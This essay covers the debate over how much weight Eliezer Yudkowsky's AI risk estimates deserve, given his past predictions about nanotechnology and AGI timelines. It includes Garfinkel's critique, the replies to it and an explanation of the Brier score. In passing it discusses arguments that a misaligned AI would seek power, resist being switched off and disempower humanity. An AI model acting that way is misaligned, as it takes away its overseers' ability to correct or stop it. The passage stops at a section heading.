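# Judging AI risk researchers by their past predictions

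## What deference is, and how the 2022 dispute began

Some researchers believe that advanced AI could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that such "misaligned" AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Judging how likely this is requires long arguments about machine learning, economics and the nature of intelligence, which most people can't check for themselves. So they look at what people who have studied the subject think, as they would with a medical question.

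AI risk researchers disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent more than twenty years on the problem, thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few per cent, which he still regarded as extremely high. A newcomer who cannot fault either man's reasoning has to decide how much to defer to each. Since 2022, researchers and commentators have argued over whether a thinker's past predictions about technology should settle that, with Yudkowsky as the main test case.

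### Deference and the two kinds of credence

People defer when they move their beliefs or actions toward someone else's because of who that person is, beyond what the person's arguments have shown them directly. For example, a reader defers if they lose track of an argument halfway through but still move toward its conclusion because the author is clever and has thought about the subject for decades, but not if they change their mind by following each step. Most real cases mix deference with direct persuasion, and Garfinkel thinks non-experts should form their views this way.

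A person's deference weight for an adviser is the share of influence they give that adviser's views. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Suppose a student works through the introductory material and arrives at a credence of 10% in an AI catastrophe. This is the student's personal credence, reached before any adjustment for what others think. The student then learns that a respected researcher says 99%. If the student takes a weighted average and gives the researcher a weight of 30%, the student's all-things-considered credence is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 99%, or about 37%. With a weight of 5%, it would be about 14%. Real people have several advisers and seldom do this calculation, but the example shows how much the weight can affect the result when an adviser's number is extreme.

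The distinction matters for advisers too. If five researchers all say 50%, but four of them got there by deferring to the fifth, a newcomer has heard only one independent opinion. Garfinkel worried about "deference cascades" of this sort, in which a well-known figure's view spreads through people who are partly relying on each other. In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a related worry, that rewarding advisers who mostly report all-things-considered credences would lead people to defer to people who were themselves deferring.

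### Calibration and the Brier score

The accuracy of an adviser's earlier predictions is one obvious kind of evidence for how much weight to give their opinion, and forecasters have standard ways of measuring it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. About 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability come true. If only half of them do, the forecaster is overconfident. Calibration alone is fairly easy to achieve, and it doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

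The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. For each question it takes the gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and then averages over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on the same three questions:

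| Question | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Squared gap | Cautious forecaster | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 2 | Yes (1) | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
| 3 | No (0) | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.27 | | 0.18 |

Both forecasters favored the correct outcome on the first two questions and the wrong one on the third. The cautious one still scores better, because squaring penalizes a confident miss heavily, and the bold one scores slightly worse than someone who said 50% each time. With only three questions, a single outcome can reverse the ranking. If the third event had happened, the bold forecaster would have scored 0.005 and the cautious one 0.11.

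Both measures need stated probabilities and clear outcomes. Much of what Yudkowsky and his critics have said about the future of AI has neither, which is a large part of why they could argue about his record at such length.

### The people and the forums

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that he helped found in 2000 under another name. Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, names him and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the people most responsible for developing and popularising the worry about misaligned AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, took Yudkowsky's side in several comment threads. The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether AI would undergo a "fast takeoff", a jump from modest ability to far beyond human ability within hours to weeks. People on every side of the later dispute drew evidence from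 that debate.

The other main participants worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a collection of chat logs, lists Paul Christiano at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Ngo at OpenAI and Rohin Shah at DeepMind. Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Garfinkel all took the risk from AI seriously. They objected to the confidence of Yudkowsky's estimate, or disagreed with one another about how much that confidence should count against him.

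Nearly all of this took place on two websites. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, and that has funded a lot of AI safety research. Their readerships overlap, and some of the best arguments are in the comments.

### From the chat logs to June 2022

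Between September and November 2021, Yudkowsky and others at MIRI held a series of online discussions with researchers from elsewhere. Bensinger edited the logs, which are deliberately raw, and posted them in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. According to MIRI's index to the series, Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" because he thought the field had made almost no progress on alignment. Ngo pressed him on why alignment should be so hard, and Christiano argued with him about how fast AI would advance. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing methods steadily over the coming decades, with effects that grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. He expected AGI to come as a surprise and to very quickly become powerful enough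 to save or destroy the world. According to MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022), the last of the logs came out at the end of that month.

Yudkowsky thought that past events supported his side of the disagreement. In one exchange with Christiano, he claimed that history since his 2008 debate with Hanson had fitted his own views better than Hanson's. Christiano wanted predictions about the future that the two of them could bet on. They found these surprisingly hard to come up with, and agreed on only one bet, about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

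In April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he meant the pessimism. He wrote that survival was out of reach and that people should instead try to raise humanity's log odds of surviving. On that scale, going from one chance in a million to two in a million is about as large a gain as going from 1% to 2%. Garfinkel took the essay to mean that Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at virtually 100%, and wrote most of his own post over the following weeks.

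Around the same time, Yudkowsky was making scornful remarks about Metaculus, a website where users post probabilities and are scored on them. Its users had moved their forecasts for the arrival of general AI much earlier, and he thought they should have anticipated the change years before. On 20 May, the LessWrong user Jotto999 (2022) complained in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky had no comparable scored forecasts of his own. The post drew more than a hundred comments, including replies from Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bensinger.

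On 5 June, Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin* (2022), usually called by its subtitle, "A List of Lethalities". It gives 43 numbered reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky stressed that he was asking for little. He would accept a way to get a powerful AGI to carry out one world-changing task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He claimed that humanity was not on course to manage even this.

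Two replies appeared on 19 June. A few years earlier, Garfinkel had read old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and he came away with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's record than he had expected. In his post, he set out some of the old claims and used them to argue that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

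Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, mostly criticized Yudkowsky's arguments. He listed 19 points of agreement, including that AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and 27 points of disagreement. He put the chance of humanity losing control of its future to AI at about 20%. He also discussed Yudkowsky's track record. If the last twenty years had vindicated Yudkowsky's way of thinking, Christiano wrote, then Yudkowsky should be able to predict better than people who think differently, and Christiano offered to compete with him.

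Ngo downvoted Garfinkel's post and told people to read Christiano's instead. He agreed that many people were relying too heavily on Yudkowsky's views. But he thought the post's conclusion was much too strong, and that its method favoured people who had never made a claim bold enough to turn out wrong.

### Why anyone thought it mattered

The dispute was partly a squabble about one man's standing, but it also had practical stakes, because a community that believes doom is near-certain will spend its money and working lives differently from one that puts the chance at 5%.

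In the comments under Garfinkel's post, Shah considered how a funder should value work on preventing engineered pandemics that could end humanity. That work achieves nothing if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. If the chance of AI doom is 99.99%, which was Shah's reading of Yudkowsky's view, the work matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, as Shah believed, it matters in more than half of them. The estimated value of the same grant therefore differs by a factor of thousands, depending on whose estimate the funder adopts. Ngo replied that this calculation uses only half of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also seems to think that money can do very little about AI, so a funder who deferred to him on both points would have much less reason to move all their money from pandemic prevention to AI. This is a good objection to the calculation, but the choice of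 adviser remains about as important.

The same problem arises when people choose careers. Shah asked whether people should attempt technical alignment research or instead try to build a culture of secrecy inside the AI companies. He also asked what a beginner should read. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of existing alignment papers less than a 1% chance of helping someone become an effective researcher, while Shah himself would say more than 50%.

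Garfinkel was also concerned about morale and reputation. He had heard worrying anecdotes about how people were taking the news, and was especially concerned about newcomers to the community, who might defer to its famous members without knowing how widely opinions varied. The LessWrong post *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* granted most of Yudkowsky's premises but called his framing demotivating and depressing. Garfinkel also feared that extreme claims without strong support would make the whole field look irrational or cultish and put off people it needed to recruit. The audience has grown since then. MIRI (2025) describes a change of strategy in early 2024 toward communicating its views, and as more people hear those views, more will be unable to check the arguments.

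Yudkowsky did not ask for this deference. Garfinkel acknowledges in his first footnote that Yudkowsky has put a huge amount of time into laying out his reasoning so that people can judge it for themselves, and has often warned against deferring too much. In point 41 of *AGI Ruin*, for example, Yudkowsky writes that agreeing with the list does not make anyone a core alignment researcher, since that takes the ability to write such a list unprompted, and that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken. But very few readers could have written the list. His confidence will influence the rest to some degree, and they still need to decide how much weight to give it.

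The 2022 exchanges produced three positions. Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky's record gives people reason to discount his estimates. Ngo argued that those who saw the problem early have earned more trust than almost anyone else, even if they are overconfident. Jotto999 argued that informal claims, made without a probability, a date or an agreed test, do not add up to a track record. Their disagreements are about which old claims count, how much one can infer from a few outcomes, how well the alternative advisers have done, whether skill at forecasting AI progress extends to AI risk, and how to use a person's record to decide how much weight to give their views.

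## The case for discounting: Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's past claims

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel asked people to give Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who have studied the problem at length. He still thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading. In the comments, he suggested treating Yudkowsky as one voice among a dozen or so, while allowing for the possibility that his risk estimates run high.

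Garfinkel described his own estimate of the risk, a low to mid single-digit percentage, as volatile. He did not claim that his forecasting record was better than Yudkowsky's. In a footnote, he suggested that a newcomer might do better to go by the average view of smart people who have studied the problem, although he suspected that this group also tends to overestimate the risk.

Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else and came up with many of the original arguments, which are both obvious reasons to give his views extra weight. Garfinkel countered with six examples from Yudkowsky's past. He called them cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad, but fair when people already respect someone very highly and that person often draws attention to his own successes. He also thought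 there was about a 50% chance that he would eventually want to correct something in the post.

### Extinction from nanotechnology

Molecular nanotechnology, as the engineer Eric Drexler imagined it, would use tiny machines to build almost anything atom by atom, including weapons. In an essay he last revised around 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and considered it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it. His solution was to build a superintelligent AI first. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which originally set out to build AGI itself.

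The date was wrong, since nobody had built anything like this by 2010 or by the time Garfinkel wrote. The forecast's other claim, that the technology would wipe out humanity by default once it existed, has not been tested.

Bensinger thought that Yudkowsky wrote most of the essay at 17 and added the 2010 date at about 20. He also found the line about misuse ambiguous, since "virtually certain" might apply to some misuse or to misuse on the scale of extinction. And Yudkowsky's date was only a few years earlier than the ballpark figure of 2013 that he attributed to Drexler, the world's main authority on the subject. Bensinger didn't think this excused the error, because a wrong answer is still wrong when it comes from deferring to an expert. He accepted the example as fair evidence that Yudkowsky's technology forecasts may tend to be too early.

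Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was much less accommodating and compared the criticism to digging up someone's old high-school essay and attacking its position on communism. Early in high school, he had himself believed any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year and the American surveillance state was about to bring down the economy. He was confident he could find worse opinions than Yudkowsky's in the youth of every leading figure in effective altruism.

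Garfinkel later rejected this "dumb high school essay" comparison. He argued that teenagers pick up many silly opinions secondhand and do nothing about them, whereas Yudkowsky reached his view after a lot of thought, helped found an organisation because of it, and spent years working on it. Garfinkel also thought the old belief closely resembled the current one, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon kill everyone.

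Bensinger thought the comparison favored Yudkowsky over the high-schoolers, because acting on an unusual belief is better than holding it idly. Habryka added that he himself had spent a good part of his teens fighting surveillance, and that Yudkowsky differed mainly in being home-schooled and used to doing things on his own. These are reasonable points about character, but a reader deciding what to make of a 99% chance of doom needs to know how sure Yudkowsky tends to become on limited evidence. Bensinger granted that acting to this degree suggests Yudkowsky was confident.

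Garfinkel couldn't find out when Yudkowsky changed his mind. In a mailing-list post from around 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, so he doesn't seem to have dropped the idea straight away. He later told readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

One commenter objected that if Yudkowsky had been right, nobody would be left to give him credit, so perhaps our survival shouldn't count against him. Another replied with a hypothetical case in which you are tied up in a room with a friend, who is 99% sure that a device in the corner is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Ten minutes pass without an explosion. The chance of this was 1 in 1,024 if the device is a bomb, and it was certain if the device isn't. Your friend's confidence should therefore fall from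 99% to about 9%, even though neither of you would have survived to observe an explosion. The first commenter mostly conceded the point. The nanotechnology prediction is even easier to judge, because people who had narrowly escaped disaster would expect to find the technology almost ready, and it was nowhere near ready.

### Transhuman AI by about 2010

In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In the next sentence of the original, he called this only a guess that depended heavily on funding. His team built no such AI in that window, so the prediction clearly failed.

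Garfinkel was mainly interested in what the date implied about Yudkowsky's opinion of his own ideas. The institute planned a new programming language called Flare and claimed in its documentation that Flare would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. It also presented a separate design document as the first serious attempt at designing an AI that could become smarter than humans. By 2005 at the latest, Yudkowsky thought that an improved version of his theory of general intelligence might let a handful of brilliant people build AGI. Garfinkel didn't know of any promising later work that built on these projects. But he admitted that he hadn't properly read the two main technical papers, which weakens his charge that Yudkowsky overrated his technical work. Still, Yudkowsky's confidence in a handful of people is harder to attribute to youth than the nanotechnology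 essay, because he turned 26 in 2005 and the website's disavowal only covered work up to 2001.

Habryka thought the 2001 forecast sounded more like a 70% range than a 90% one, and that AGI by 2020 wasn't a crazy guess to make in 2000. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) also suggests a softer reading. In it, Yudkowsky set 2010 as the target for completing the project, preferably 2005. He stressed that he was describing how to change the future, not projecting its course, so missing the target doesn't mean he got a forecast wrong.

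A 1999 mailing-list post from Yudkowsky's address is harder to excuse. It gave 2020 as the date by which other AI researchers would "think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things, and 2005 as the date by which he would like to have the job done. Allowing for some teenage bravado, he seems to have thought that his leadership might save the field fifteen years, which is the sort of overestimate Garfinkel had in mind.

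On the other hand, Yudkowsky's 2020 date for the rest of the field has held up fairly well. It was close to the 2021 date he had calculated in a 1996 essay, which is included in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. He got that date by extrapolating from hardware trends and assuming that better computers would speed up the design of the next ones. In 2023, a commenter under Garfinkel's post who expected AGI during the 2020s argued that 2020 was much closer to the truth than anything most people would have said in 1999, when they generally dismissed the idea. Garfinkel's list includes Yudkowsky's prediction about his own team, which was badly wrong, but omits his prediction about the field as a whole, which was perhaps not far off.

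Bensinger conceded most of this example. He called it "very dumb" to believe that the institute's first, unvetted idea would work, although he didn't blame Yudkowsky for trying it. The writer Gwern Branwen, who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, disagreed about the technical papers. He remembered Flare as vaporware that took almost no effort. He also said that Yudkowsky had never denied that other approaches to AI could work, and had favored formal, provable methods because he thought the alternatives would be extremely dangerous. Garfinkel was inclined to trust Gwern's memory over his own on that point, but he still saw no sign that the theory had been a promising route to AGI that deep learning happened to beat.

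### Small, sudden AI that needs little computing power

Garfinkel's remaining claims about AI are harder to score, because by 2022 none of them had resolved in the way the first two had.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the scenario he tended to visualize as "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team has a few deep insights and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and the AI improves itself and then quickly takes over the world. Hanson asked about economic output rising by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky said that didn't sound right, except perhaps at the tail end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before nanotechnology, and more after it. Garfinkel acknowledged that twenty orders of magnitude was not a considered estimate, but he thought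 even ten would be an extreme prediction.

Garfinkel found the reasons for it weak. For example, Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, and that humans seem to differ from chimpanzees by a fairly small change in brain architecture. Garfinkel accepted that about ten million lines of code might be enough to specify a system that can learn to do whatever a person can do. But we can't infer from this what is holding researchers back. They might need a clever insight, or they might already have a good enough design and need vastly more computing power to train it.

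By 2022, computing power and data had clearly been central to progress in AI, and Garfinkel thought the prediction was very likely to fail. Habryka replied that it was approximately correct and that he still expected highly discontinuous progress. Bensinger, a close colleague of Yudkowsky's, agreed that Yudkowsky had put too much probability on clean, understandable routes to AGI and had therefore underestimated how much computing power it would take. However, Bensinger still expected AGI to bring a large, sudden jump in ability, and that question remained open. How well Yudkowsky and Hanson did in the debate overall is a separate argument.

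### Near-decisive arguments and coherence

The next example concerns Yudkowsky's level of confidence more than a prediction. He recalled that in the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, and Garfinkel thought the arguments available at the time had too many gaps to support a number that high. In particular, they relied on a fast takeoff, which many researchers later found less convincing. Garfinkel wasn't claiming that Yudkowsky was wrong about the danger.

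Habryka denied that the arguments needed a fast takeoff. He thought people would be in serious trouble whether AI took a week or four years to go from human level to vastly beyond it. Garfinkel cited two texts in reply. In a 2016 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky had listed rapid gains in capability among the claims that together made the problem critical. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which drew heavily on Yudkowsky's work, spent two chapters on fast takeoff and the power it might confer before discussing an AI's goals. Habryka then agreed that the classic arguments assumed a takeoff of between a week and ten years. The two ended up fairly close in their reading of the old arguments, but disagreed over whether a takeoff that might last several years should count as "fast".

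They came no closer to agreeing on whether 50% was too high. Habryka's own estimate was above 50%, so he thought Yudkowsky had probably been underconfident. Bensinger thought that a few simple observations about how powerful intelligence is, and how badly human brains work, were enough to make a sudden takeoff very likely. Using this example to decide how far to trust Yudkowsky is somewhat circular, because whether he looks overconfident or early depends on how high the reader already thinks AI risk is. Garfinkel seems to have been aware of the problem, since he told readers who found his criticisms unfair to disregard the example.

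The same difficulty affects his example about coherence arguments. These start from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices obey certain consistency rules behaves as if it were maximizing a single quantity, called utility. Some people concluded from this that a highly intelligent AI would pursue some goal relentlessly, and so would want power and resist being switched off.

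Yudkowsky made a coherence argument central to a 2016 introductory talk on AI risk. Garfinkel thought that later critics, including Shah, had shown that such arguments imply little or nothing about how real AI systems will behave. If so, Yudkowsky had greatly overrated one of his main arguments.

Shah replied in the comments that this wasn't quite his view. He objected specifically to the argument that a smart AI will look to us like a utility maximizer, so it will seek power, so we are doomed. He had more sympathy for the argument that people will probably build AI with beliefs about the world and separate goals, because they will build it to get things done and this design usually helps, and that an AI with bad goals will have reasons to seek power. Shah thought the 2016 talk would lead most listeners to the first argument, and said similar rhetoric had once led him to it. But he could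 imagine someone giving that talk with the second argument in mind and losing the nuance when compressing it. Habryka, who had spent more than five hours looking into this with Shah and Ngo, concluded that people had misunderstood the argument and that Yudkowsky had never claimed the theorem was enough on its own.

This is the weakest of the six. Garfinkel relied on Shah's criticism, and Shah himself wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had made the mistake.

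### The missing acknowledgement

Garfinkel's last complaint was that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account. Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003 and had written about his early mistakes. But Garfinkel remembered those essays as mainly explaining why Yudkowsky had taken so long to worry about misaligned AI. He couldn't find one in which Yudkowsky wrote that he had spent years expecting nanotechnology to kill everyone, had been wrong, and now forecast extinction differently as a result.

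In Yudkowsky's defense, a colleague from MIRI cited about 20,000 words of essays, with titles such as "My Childhood Death Spiral" and "The Magnitude of His Own Folly". Habryka found a more direct passage in an imaginary dialogue by Yudkowsky. A character calls a "certain teenaged futurist" absurd for predicting in 1999 that AI would transcend humanity in 2020 and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. Yudkowsky, as himself, answers that almost nobody was putting probability distributions on such things in 1999. He also credits the young man with being plainly wrong in a way he could notice, whereas a more dignified forecaster would have hidden behind a wide range of dates. Yudkowsky thus admits that the forecasts failed and draws a lesson about method, but he doesn't say there whether the experience should make anyone more cautious about his current forecast of extinction, which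 was Garfinkel's question.

Habryka also pointed out that Yudkowsky still believes what he said about sudden progress, AI risk and coherence, so he can hardly call those views errors without lying. The complaint can therefore apply only to nanotechnology and the plan to build AI by 2010. Disowning his old views on these two subjects doesn't remove them from the record. As one commenter put it, if Yudkowsky gets to disavow his mistakes, so does everyone else. But Habryka was right that visibly learning from a mistake should count for something, since it makes a repeat less likely.

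### From past overconfidence to a present discount

Garfinkel argues roughly that Yudkowsky has repeatedly made dramatic claims about technology with too much confidence, which suggests a lasting tendency. Yudkowsky's present estimate of AI risk is another dramatic, confident claim about technology, so the same tendency has probably inflated it. Garfinkel concludes that people should discount the estimate enough to cancel out the extra weight that Yudkowsky's long experience would otherwise give it.

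There is little evidence for the word "repeatedly". Garfinkel wrote in the comments that Yudkowsky had made an apparently overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and Habryka replied that the only two strong examples came from the same very early stage. Habryka seems basically right about the dated predictions. Yudkowsky's underestimate of computing power came later, and Bensinger conceded it, but that error was more about the route to AGI than about danger. A hostile researcher could also find a few bad predictions in almost anyone's old writing.

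Still, Yudkowsky's sympathizers grant the charge of lasting overconfidence more readily than the other criticisms. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, and so did a commenter who believed he was about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk from 2004 to 2014. Longtime readers have seen how he argues about many subjects, which is probably better evidence than anything he wrote about nanotechnology at 20.

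But overconfidence and a bias toward doom are different faults that call for different corrections. If Yudkowsky is too sure of whatever he believes, a reader should move his 99% some way toward the middle, perhaps to 80% or 90%. Lowering it further to 5% requires evidence that he predicts disaster too often. The nanotechnology forecast is the only clear case on Garfinkel's list. The plan to build transhuman AI by 2010 was, if anything, far too optimistic. Bensinger agreed that AI was the second technology Yudkowsky had raised the alarm about, after nanotechnology. But two is a small number, and Bensinger thought both technologies were among the main ways humanity could destroy itself.

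Yudkowsky also hasn't always expected things to happen too soon. According to the MIRI colleague, he probably had longer AI timelines in 2010 or 2014 than most other people in effective altruism who worried about AI. He also expected, more than the researcher Carl Shulman did, that computers would take a long time to master Go. In those years, MIRI usually explained its concern by saying that alignment might take decades, not that AGI was close. This makes it harder to treat him as someone who has repeatedly predicted imminent catastrophe since 1999.

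Yudkowsky's mistaken nanotechnology prediction is a decent reason to distrust his claim that superintelligent AI will arrive soon, but a weaker reason to distrust his claim that it will be fatal. He got nanotechnology's arrival date wrong, and nobody yet knows whether he was wrong about what would happen after it arrived. His current pessimism depends heavily on what will happen if someone builds a superintelligent AI, whenever that may be.

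Garfinkel's six examples could show that Yudkowsky deserves less weight than his experience suggests, but not that he deserves exactly as much as any other smart person in the field. To show that, Garfinkel would have had to say how much weight the experience deserved to begin with, and look at Yudkowsky's successes as well as his failures. Ngo also pointed out that a reader could correct an overconfident adviser's numbers and still give the corrected view a lot of weight.

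### What Garfinkel took back and what he kept

After many people had commented, Garfinkel posted a long reply to his own post, conceding that its main thesis was "importantly under-supported". He had given reasons to trust Yudkowsky less but had done little to weigh them against reasons to trust him more. He thought he should have either defended that comparison properly or presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's risk estimates are.

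Garfinkel also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. He originally planned to argue that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, and he picked the examples that immediately came to mind. He then realised that he couldn't show these were the guiding beliefs, and that his selection was very plausibly biased. He didn't want to spend the time on a thorough review, so he dropped the broader claim and labelled the examples as cherry-picked. Because the six examples weren't drawn evenly from Yudkowsky's career, they can't show how often he goes wrong.

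Garfinkel said that comments by Shah and Habryka might lead him to remove the example about coherence arguments. He would also have narrowed his claim about takeoff to say only that being very confident in a fast takeoff was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, before anyone had answered some fairly obvious objections. He wasn't claiming that researchers now agree takeoff will be slow. As evidence that the objections had force, he cited the number of people whose minds were later changed by slow-takeoff arguments. Bensinger didn't think anyone should have needed the newer discussion to become confident in a fast takeoff.

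Garfinkel still thought that the record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should publicly discuss the records of influential thinkers. Bensinger disliked the post but agreed about public discussion. Garfinkel also still believed that deference to Yudkowsky was affecting many people's views. He argued that the "death with dignity" essay had caused a great stir with hardly any new argument, and he couldn't imagine it having that effect if someone else had written it. Bensinger objected that the essay followed hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the MIRI conversations. Another commenter doubted that many readers had finished those, since they were very long and had no summaries.

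Garfinkel also denied that Yudkowsky's influence was a reason to defer to him. He accepted that Yudkowsky had probably done a lot of good by getting people to take AI risk seriously. But he argued that Yudkowsky's judgment would be just as good if he had never published his writing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads. One commenter sensibly replied that choosing to publish those ideas was itself a judgment about what mattered, and it seems to have been a good one. Garfinkel took much the same view of being first as of being influential, saying that it earns some extra weight but that other evidence can outweigh it.

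### Later uses of the list

The following year, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog drew on Garfinkel's examples in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023) but dropped several of the qualifications. Garfinkel had reported that Yudkowsky predicted transhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely in 2008 or 2010. Bentham's Bulldog wrote only that Yudkowsky had predicted his team would build superintelligence, probably between 2008 and 2010. He mentioned that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast, but still compared him to financial pundits who are always predicting a recession.

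He also added errors from philosophy. One was in Yudkowsky's attack on the "zombie argument", which holds that because we can conceive of a physical copy of a person with no consciousness, consciousness must be something more than physical. Yudkowsky assumed that anyone who accepts this argument believes consciousness has no effects on the world. David Chalmers, the argument's best-known defender, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that he accepted the possibility of zombies but did not hold that belief. We can check this error without waiting for future events, so in that respect it is better evidence of overconfidence than Garfinkel's disputed examples, though it has little to do with AI forecasting.

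Bentham's Bulldog concluded that on a question where he is no expert, Yudkowsky's opinion gives him "virtually no evidence" either way. This goes much further than Garfinkel, who wanted to give Yudkowsky's views the same weight as other serious researchers'. A pundit who forecasts a recession every year tells us nothing, because he would forecast one whatever the facts were. That comparison would justify Bentham's Bulldog's conclusion only if Yudkowsky also predicted doom whatever the facts were. But around 2000, Yudkowsky was racing to build superintelligent AI because he expected it to save the world, and he later changed his mind.

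Yudkowsky faced the charge of overconfidence again in 2025, when he and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bentham's Bulldog criticised them in a review for being far too certain. He put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which he still regarded as insanely high. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that attacking the authors' confidence was ad hominem and irrelevant to whether the book's thesis was true. The book argues that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of this. Harms even thought a non-expert would be making an error to finish one short book as pessimistic as its authors. He also thought a critic with an estimate of 2.6% should worry more about his own overconfidence.

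Harms was right that a bad forecast about nanotechnology can't refute an argument about AI. But he attributed the authors' pessimism to many years of looking for solutions without finding any, and he pointed out that the reviewer knew almost nothing about those years. Most of the book's readers don't either. If the book's arguments leave them less confident than the authors, they can narrow the gap only by relying on the authors' judgment, which makes Yudkowsky's earlier judgments fair evidence.

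## The case for trusting those who saw the problem early

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. Commenting on *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than anyone else who is smart and has spent a while on AI risk. Ngo ranked Yudkowsky among the handful of people who had thought best about a very hard subject. He wanted people to shift their views in Yudkowsky's general direction more than in almost anyone else's.

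### The price of entry

When Yudkowsky started working on AI risk, nobody had written the questions to forecast. Someone had to notice that there might be a problem, find words for it, and guess how it would unfold with almost no data. This differs from weather forecasting, where someone else writes the question and it concerns everyday events. Ngo called a mixed track record "the price of entry" because he thought anyone who identifies a new problem this way will also get things wrong.

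He also thought Garfinkel's method made cautious people look better than they should. One researcher might publish ten bold claims in 2005, of which four now look right and six look silly, while a colleague publishes nothing until 2015 and then endorses the four good ones. Someone searching the archives for mistakes will find six by the first researcher and none by the second, even though the second learned everything from the first. Ngo suspected that most people with clean records had kept them by never making big claims, largely because they couldn't have come up with the early ideas.

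Another commenter worried that fewer people will spend years on a speculative idea if one old failure affects how readers judge all their later work. This is a good reason to be kind to people who try things, but it isn't evidence about whether a particular person's estimate is too high.

Ngo's case depends on good original ideas being rare. He believed that a handful of people produce most of them, and that this is hard to see in hindsight. An argument seems obvious once you have heard it, so you underestimate how badly you would have done at inventing it, and how many dumb things you would have said along the way.

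Gwern remembered that even on SL4, a mailing list for the far fringe of futurism, many people thought any AI would automatically be friendly, because they saw human values as something like a law of physics. The standard answer today is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. Gwern thought newcomers didn't realize how few people accepted this in the 1990s.

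But Yudkowsky was not among the first to accept it. Another commenter found an exchange from December 1998 on the Extropians mailing list in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without having any motivation to act morally. Bostrom later borrowed ideas from Yudkowsky too, and *Superintelligence* uses several terms from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. This doesn't weaken Ngo's general argument, because Bostrom was also a pioneer, but it makes it harder to credit the whole field to one man's insight.

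### The field's move toward Yudkowsky

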